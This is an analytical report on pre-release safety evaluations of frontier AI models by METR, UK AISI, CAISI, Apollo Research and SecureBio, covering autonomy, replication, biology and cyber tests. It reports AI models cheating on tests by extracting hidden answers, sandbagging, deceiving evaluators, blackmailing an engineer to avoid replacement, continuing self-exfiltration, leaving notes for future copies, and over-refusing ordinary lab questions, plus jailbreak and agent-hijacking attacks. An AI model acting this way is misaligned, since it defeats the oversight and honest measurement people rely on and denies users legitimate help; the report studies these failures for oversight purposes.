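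All of these can happen before a model goes on sale, so METR tried to judge both what GPT-5 could do and what further development might produce. It measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% time horizon at 26 minutes. It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated research or rogue replication.

METR set out the reasoning most fully in its November 2025 report on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It first checked whether the new model fitted the historical trend. The model's horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, a modest improvement on GPT-5, and other benchmarks showed similarly modest gains. METR then projected the trend forward, pessimistically assuming that OpenAI had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier and that growth would be at the upper end of the range of rates. This gave a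 worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours.

Finally, METR expected such a model to fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, and said that rogue replication would require it to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR also treated benchmark results as a rough ceiling on real-world performance, because agents that solved hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

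The last step is the most vulnerable, because agents' clumsiness in everyday settings is an observation about past models and could disappear without affecting the measured time horizon. METR itself identified a separate problem with the GPT-5 conclusion. It applied only to "incremental" development, which METR had defined as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. This is close to a claim that development will be safe as long as it doesn't produce much more capable models. In November METR switched to a fixed period of six months, provided there was no exceptional breakthrough or increase in computing power.

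METR also needed information from OpenAI about things it could not test. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist about the capabilities it expected, the pressures the model faced in training, elicitation, and the tools and access available to the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also depended heavily on a similar list of answers from OpenAI, which METR published in summary. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The last answer mattered because METR was using another AI model to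 search the written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. Finding none would mean little if training had taught GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. METR assumed that all the answers were true and did not verify any of them independently.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the effect of cheating

By June 2026 the time horizon had become hard to measure. For its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This was much better access than ARC had for GPT-4. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The model included exploits in some intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected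 answer.

METR's estimate of the horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has a defect. If cheats count as failures, the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low, because the model may have been able to do the tasks honestly and only found a quicker way. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

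Cheating had made much less difference seven months earlier. Counting cheats as successes raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from about 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, and METR could reasonably say that its conclusion held either way. The same change raised the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold.

METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Instead, it inferred from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion is plausible but less independent than one from METR's own tests. The trend is also weak evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities, which is when an outside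 test would be most useful.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported internal incidents of fairly obvious misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought ordinary tests before release could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. It had already done some work of this kind, including a test in March 2026 of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents.

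OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". The same terms had applied to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report.

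### The British tests of component skills

While METR moved to general measures of autonomy, the UK AI Security Institute continued to test replication directly. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, divides replication into four skills: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running outside human control. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all according to the paper's abstract. The tasks include signing up for a cloud computing account, copying weights past security measures, and building a copy that can copy itself again.

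The best model at the time scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them has about an even chance of solving the task. So the scores indicate what a model can do at all, and a model with a high score may still fail most of its attempts.

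Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the identity check, which required a convincing selfie and a matching photograph of a forged identity document. UK AISI expected better image generators to change this soon. Models also struggled to get past more realistic protections on model weights and to keep copies running.

Success rates on UK AISI's self-replication tests then rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Models were still better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones. The newsletter Transformer, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, quotes the institute's view that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

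The tests measure each skill separately, in simplified environments that often simulate outside services, so a 60% result does not mean a 60% chance of replication. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Many copies trying at once could make up for such odds, unless an early failure alerted someone. The environments also leave out much of the resistance that a rogue model would meet from security teams, banks and the owners of the computers.

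UK AISI infers only that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, since a model that can do all of them might still fail to replicate. The tests are therefore more useful for showing that a model is safe because it cannot replicate than for showing that it is dangerous, and they become less useful for showing safety as scores rise. The results also cover only ability, and the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

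### When a model recognises the test

Some models in the British tests noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to complete the task. Others did nothing and claimed to have finished. Evaluators use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably have recognized METR's tasks as tests quite easily. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

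Such recognition weakens a pass because a pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have failed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one fails half the time when it doesn't recognise the test. If it never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test four times out of five and always behaves well when it does. It then fails only one time in ten, and a pass lowers the chance only from 10% to about 9%.

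The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to tests of ability as well as behaviour, since a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. If a model recognises a test, the evaluator can no longer assume that it behaves the same way elsewhere, though recognition alone doesn't show that it would change its behaviour or deliberately do badly.

METR looked for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, by other means. It had an AI monitor search part of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning, and people then reviewed what the monitor flagged and found no sandbagging. This result was informative but not conclusive, since the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial and METR examined only 81 transcripts. METR also argued that the model was too unreliable to mislead its evaluators in a sophisticated way without leaving evidence. That argument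 was reasonable for a model with an 80% time horizon of about half an hour, but it weakens as models become more capable.

### Whether any of these tests could have stopped a release

A worrying result from ARC's tests of GPT-4 could have persuaded OpenAI to delay the release, but OpenAI was not obliged to. It had no safety framework or stated threshold for replication at the time, so neither side had defined what would count as failure. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research and testing before the release. Forecasters it hired predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure on other companies to race. But OpenAI did not delay the launch for the tests ARC still needed to do. It went ahead based on a negative result from an early version, although its own system card called for more testing before a reliable judgment could be made.

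By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI had thresholds but no longer had one for replication, so a finding that GPT-5 could replicate would not have required OpenAI to hold the model back. If METR had found that GPT-5 could fully automate AI research, that could have supported a Critical rating, but OpenAI's leadership would still have decided whether the evidence justified it.

METR shared its preliminary results six days before the release, which left time to postpone the launch but little time to investigate a disputed finding. A postponement would also have come too late to prevent risks from the model's use inside OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had already deployed GPT-5 widely within the company before outside tests ended, and the threats METR assessed do not depend on public release.

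GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to a result that could have been read as a failure. In November 2025, METR was reassured partly because it expected time horizons to stay below 20 hours for the next six months. Seven months later, two of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far above that level. METR had never said that danger begins at 20 hours, and OpenAI had not committed to withholding a model at any particular horizon, so the higher estimates required no action. If someone had set a limit of, say, 40 hours in advance, the decision would have depended on how to score cheating, which METR could not settle.

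METR never reported that an OpenAI model had reached a dangerous level of autonomy, so these reviews cannot show how OpenAI would have responded. If METR had concluded this about GPT-5.6 Sol from confidential evidence, OpenAI could have released the model and legally prevented METR from publishing the warning.

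## Claude Opus 4, biological weapons risk and an evaluator's advice against release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after two warnings unlike any from METR's tests of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's biology tests put the model so close to a threshold that the company added safeguards before release. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version at all because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic's policy specified a response to the biology results but not to Apollo's advice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, describes both warnings.

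### How evaluators measure help with a weapon

The biology threshold concerned whether a model could give significant help with biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. Anthropic measured this help against what those people could do with the tools available in 2023.

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use substitute tests. Knowledge tests are easy enough to repeat on every checkpoint, but they don't measure whether a person could use the answers. Expert red-teamers can notice dangers that fixed questions miss, though another specialist might judge the same conversation differently. Uplift trials, which compare people with and without the model, come closest to real use because they capture users' mistakes, such as asking poor questions and believing wrong answers.

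Anthropic also divides its tests by what a result can show. A "rule-out" test is one that a dangerous model should do well on, so a low score is evidence that the model is below the threshold. A "rule-in" test is hard enough that passing it would be evidence of danger, and it usually requires a human trial. Most of the tests on Opus 4 were rule-out tests, on which a high score removes a reason to think the model is safe but doesn't show that it is dangerous.

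### The planning trial

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contractors and put them in groups of 8 to 10. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

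The control group scored an average of 25% (±13 points), compared with 63% (±13) for the group with Opus 4 and 42% (±11) for the group with Sonnet 4. Anthropic divided each assisted group's average by the control group's to get an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more, or a gap of at least 80 points between the groups, would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was just within the acceptable range. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 would mean an assisted score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's. If both averages were wrong by their full margins in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic reasonably concluded that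 the result was too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

If Anthropic applied the upper limit to these averages, no model could have reached it. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times and a gap of 75 points. The trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not have shown significant added risk by Anthropic's own standard.

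A written plan is also a poor stand-in for an attack. Anthropic called trials based on written plans substantially weaker proxies, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and found even this kind of trial only at Anthropic.

The other biology tests gave a mixed picture.

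| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks for an AI agent | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous Claude model |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
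| Designing DNA that evades screening | A fully workable design that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Three days of red-teaming by Deloitte | None fixed | Substantially more risk at some stages; critical errors remained |

On one virology task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold that was supposed to confirm the danger, but Anthropic said only that the virology results increased its concern. The score may overstate the help a novice would get, because it came from the best of five attempts and a novice may not know which attempt is right. Anthropic made this argument about a different biology test. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

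### Stricter safeguards without a finding of danger

Anthropic explained at the release that its policy at the time required stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold for them. It therefore did not have to decide whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. It released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections and called this precautionary and provisional. Sonnet 4 kept the weaker Level 2 protections because Anthropic could rule out that it needed Level 3.

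At Level 2, Anthropic trained models to refuse weapons requests and guarded against opportunistic theft. Level 3 required security that could withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, and added measures aimed narrowly at preventing weapons-related help. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic had started building the Level 3 protections before any of its models required them. Without that preparation, Anthropic would have had to respond to the same biology results by either delaying Opus 4 or breaking its policy.

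Anthropic reported a test in which its new safeguards blocked every harmful answer to its biology prompts. But each prompt was a single, openly harmful request, so the test gives little evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a determined user with a jailbreak. Anthropic opened a bug bounty that pays people who find jailbreaks.

Outsiders contributed to the biology evidence. Deloitte did grading and red-teaming, and SecureBio built or helped to build several of the tests. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, tested Opus 4 for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks before release. The system card names both institutes but includes none of their results, so readers can't tell whether they agreed with Anthropic. For nuclear risks, Anthropic relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level metrics and guidance because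 of secrecy.

Anthropic made the decision internally. Its Frontier Red Team wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a second internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The report included scores for every version tested, and the two executives based their decision on the release candidates and on trends during training.

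Anthropic also ruled out the next level up, which covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. An expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days testing for this with versions without refusal training. Opus 4 gave the expert some help in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged to be far from that level.

### Apollo Research's advice

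Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment of the model's behavior. Apollo tested an early snapshot, or checkpoint, of the model for deception and sabotage. In most of the tests, the model had standing instructions to pursue some goal "at any cost".

The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes persisted when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs, the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also deliberately do badly on a test if it found that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it.

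Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, and it expected the attempts it saw to fail in practice. But it was worried about how often the model schemed when deception was useful, so it wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic had also noticed much the same behaviour. It attributed most of it to a fault that made early versions far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Some would readily help plan terrorist attacks if told to. Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the data, made several further rounds of changes, and judged the problem largely solved.

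It also criticised the tests. None of them used the kind of instructions that a normal assistant would get, and the model might have realised from invented names such as "SocialMedia Co." that the situation wasn't real. These are fair reasons not to read Apollo's results as a rate of deception in ordinary use, but they do much less to explain why Opus 4 did so much worse than earlier models in Apollo's tests. Anthropic admitted that the increase over Sonnet 3.7 was "highly concerning".

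Apollo did not retest the final model before its release, and Anthropic had no results from Apollo's evaluations on that version. Anthropic instead inferred from similar scenarios in its own automated audits that the model now behaved roughly like other models already on the market. That inference may well have been right, but only Anthropic checked the fix for its own mistake, although Apollo already had the tests and a baseline for comparison.

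Anthropic's own tests of the final model also raised some concerns. In one scenario, the model learned from company emails that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It found that the model strongly preferred ethical options, such as pleading with decision-makers, when they were available. The model would also usually continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already begun one. Anthropic had added training against this only very late, and relied on its security to stop any real attempt.

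It is unclear whether Apollo's advice changed the release. Anthropic never released the snapshot that Apollo had warned about, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice. But Anthropic says it had made similar observations internally, so it would presumably have fixed the problem anyway. The system card does not attribute any delay or particular fix to Apollo.

Anthropic's policy also had no threshold for Apollo's finding. It required a formal argument about misaligned goals only once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and Anthropic's researchers agreed that Opus 4 could not. As a result, an uplift score of 2.53 on a small planning trial led to a full set of new protections, while Anthropic was free to decide how to respond to Apollo's explicit recommendation not to deploy. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that recommendation in the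 system card, since few people would otherwise have known of it.

### OpenAI's precautionary rating

OpenAI made a similar decision about biology two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could act on a user's behalf with tools such as a terminal. OpenAI treated it as High capability for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The rating triggered extra safeguards, which according to Fortune (2025) included refusing requests that might be aimed at a weapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. The magazine also quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating on the same grounds the following month.

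*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. But the High rating became less informative, because it now also covered models that might not meet its definition. Outsiders could see which safeguards were in force but could no longer tell from the rating what OpenAI believed the model could do.

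### A trial in a real laboratory

These ratings did not show whether novices could carry out the physical work. A few earlier studies, including one by Anthropic, had looked at hands-on laboratory work, but they were very small, short or both. The largest published study of the question is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a working laboratory in Massachusetts.

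The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, included the Opus 4 series and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

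The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Dividing the success rate with AI models by the rate with the internet alone gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, this interval allows a rate with AI models from about 1.6% to about 17%. The trial found no evidence that the models helped people finish, but its result is also compatible with the models more than doubling a novice's chances.

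The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

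Other results from the same trial suggest that AI models may have helped slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended almost every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The group with AI models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all five tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because Hong and colleagues had not planned it in advance and ran it only because completion rates were so low.

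The chat records help explain why high scores on biology tests did not lead to finished work. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People who used the models more did not do better in cell culture, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching.

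The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project. But they were students with four hours of training in how to use AI, not determined adversaries with years to spend, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

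### SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5

By the time that trial appeared, developers had built newer models. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. It ran four knowledge tests on the later checkpoint, which outscored every expert except one who had answered only two questions on one of the tests. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the virology test that had already stopped being informative for Opus 4.

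SecureBio learned less about practical work. The checkpoints still had their refusal training, and the later one refused so many steps of a protein-design exercise that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from it. Sometimes the model declined a request and offered a safer alternative, but then included enough detail to satisfy much of the original task. Three biologists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the checkpoints and found that making a request sound innocent could sometimes weaken a refusal. They did not test jailbreaks systematically, so SecureBio remained unsure how well the safeguards would resist a highly motivated user.

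It concluded that the refusals probably limited the help a novice could get, and that the greater concern was helping experts with sophisticated planning. SecureBio later examined a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusal training and reported meaningful uplift for experts, though the experts still had to supply judgement that the model lacked.

OpenAI summarised SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 mostly accurately in its system card. But it wrote that the tested checkpoints had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model, while SecureBio's published report describes their behaviour as consistent with that model's. The difference is small, and readers can notice it only because SecureBio published its own report. OpenAI also disclosed that the checkpoints differed slightly from the released model, and that SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the released version.

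Results depend heavily on the choice of task, and a model that knows more virology than any specialist on a panel can still be nearly useless at a particular piece of design. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 picked the one protein out of five that would bind to its target in only 0.4% of cases, even with several attempts. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 50%.

### Whether to wait for laboratory evidence

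Hong and colleagues argue that safety assessments need validation in the physical world, because benchmark scores may overstate what a novice can do with a model. Epoch AI, a research institute, adds that most of the published multiple-choice tests in this field have quickly become too easy. Once every new model beats the experts, a developer can learn almost nothing from another high score about whether the danger has grown, and safeguards triggered by such scores alone will apply to every future model.

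Safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. SecureBio gave Claude Opus 4 its test of standard laboratory methods, which a panel of experts had selected as essential for any molecular biology laboratory, and the model refused more than half the questions. A student or a vaccine researcher would have met the same refusals.

A developer that adds filters to a harmless model annoys some biologists and can relax the filters later, but leaving a dangerous model unprotected may contribute to deaths, which nobody can reverse. It therefore makes sense to take precautions even if the probability of danger is fairly small, and the laboratory trial's results are consistent with a larger one. The trial's interval includes a 2.6-fold increase in a novice's chances, and Anthropic had set its limit for acceptable risk at 2.8, though on a different and easier measure.

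The other difficulty with waiting is the time it takes. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published their results the following February, nine months after the release of Opus 4. A developer that had held the model until then would have learned only that a larger trial was necessary.

Laboratory trials are therefore better used to correct thresholds after a release. If several large trials found little benefit to novices, developers would have good reason to loosen filters that block ordinary biology. Withholding a model is much more expensive than adding filters, so a developer could fairly ask for stronger evidence before doing it. But precaution also needs an end point, because nobody can show that a company is wrong if it treats every model as possibly dangerous and never determines whether it is.

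In 2026 Anthropic went beyond "cannot rule out" and found that its models had reached CB-1, the first of its current chemical and biological thresholds, which concerns help to people with basic technical training. It found that they had not reached CB-2, which concerns models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic maintained its CB-2 judgment in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even though it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

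A larger trial with novices could test the CB-1 finding but would help little in deciding about CB-2. That decision would require comparing trained scientists working with and without the model on problems nobody has solved. Such a study would be harder to design safely, and its success rate would probably be even lower than in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where nine of 153 participants finished.

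## GPT-5.5 and testing by government institutes

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI in the United States, tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April 2026, as did SecureBio. UK AISI found a way past the model's safeguards against cyberattack. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked.

### The agreements of 2024

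The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. US AISI was part of the standards agency NIST, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

US AISI secured its own access in August 2024 by signing memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, points out that the memoranda are not legally binding. If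 a company ignored the institute's suggestions, the institute could complain but not compel it to act.

### What the first joint reports concluded

In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. They had tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and had given Anthropic their findings before the release. For each test, staff first ran the model on practice tasks, fixed the prompts and tools that were limiting its performance, and then ran the full version.

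The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of US AISI's 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. On UK AISI's "apprentice" tasks the upgraded model was ahead, with 36% against 29%. In biology, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model scored well below human experts in most cases but sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

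US AISI bypassed the safeguards in most cases using public jailbreaks, and UK AISI found that it could bypass them routinely. Both institutes noted that other developers' safeguards had the same weakness.

Neither institute drew a conclusion about the release. In the full report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers not to take the results as showing whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They tested a narrow set of abilities in a limited time. They also spent much less on running the model than it would have cost to hire a person for the same work, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

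The institutes compared the model with others already available to the public. If a new model is no better at hacking than those, releasing it probably adds little danger. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but the baseline rises with every new model, so a series of small increases in capability could lead to a model that nobody would have accepted all at once. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but the institutes did not apply one.

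The joint test of OpenAI's o1, in December 2024, came with the same warning about release and covered only capabilities. With ten attempts at each task, o1 solved 45% of the US challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On UK AISI's tasks, it did no better than the models already available. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency reviewed records of the attempts. Few private evaluators could get help from such specialists.

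However, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of o1 that made errors when it used tools or formatted its answers. It also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. The institutes adapted their software to recover from the errors, but cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

### Repairs to OpenAI's products in 2025

The institutes' work with OpenAI in 2025 had clearer practical results. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes what followed.

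CAISI first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

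The repair was fast, but customers were already using the product. Although early access helped CAISI find the flaws, it found them only after the launch. The case is therefore better evidence for continued testing than for the idea that an audit before release will catch the flaws that matter.

UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. It attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training some of its filters further. Some of the flaws came from how OpenAI had connected and configured the parts of the product, and they let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation.

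By the end of testing, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks (single methods that work across many forbidden requests), but this required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. On the live service, those warnings would probably have led OpenAI to ban the attacker before the jailbreak was ready.

This work depended on unusually deep access. UK AISI had helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards and OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off selected protections so that the institute could test others separately, and suspended account bans for the testers. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for them to find. But when a tester has only a few months, it makes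 sense to use this access to find weaknesses as quickly as possible.

The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI did not tie the work to a single launch. The company concluded that ongoing collaborations can be more valuable than one-off tests before a release.

Most of what the public knows about these successes comes from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's research with UK AISI led both companies to make security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI's post does not show how many of UK AISI's reports led to a complete fix.

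### GPT-5.5's ability to attack a network

OpenAI gave each institute two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, one that it described as representative of the launch model and one that refused fewer requests. OpenAI summarised the results in its system card. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks with five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, although the margins of error overlap.

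More worryingly, GPT-5.5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never did. The attack required 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives a later UK AISI figure of two in ten for GPT-5.5, compared with three in ten for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

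Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0.3% to 45% after one success in ten, and 7% to 65% after three. But GPT-5.5 did complete the whole attack, and its performance was still improving at UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, since it had no active defenders or security monitoring. UK AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had gained access to them. The model failed in a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

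CAISI's findings were less striking. Its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, although GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's benchmarks. CAISI also found no broad increase in dangerous biological capabilities over a helpful-only version of GPT-5. OpenAI reported these conclusions without scores, so outsiders cannot tell why the two institutes' impressions differed.

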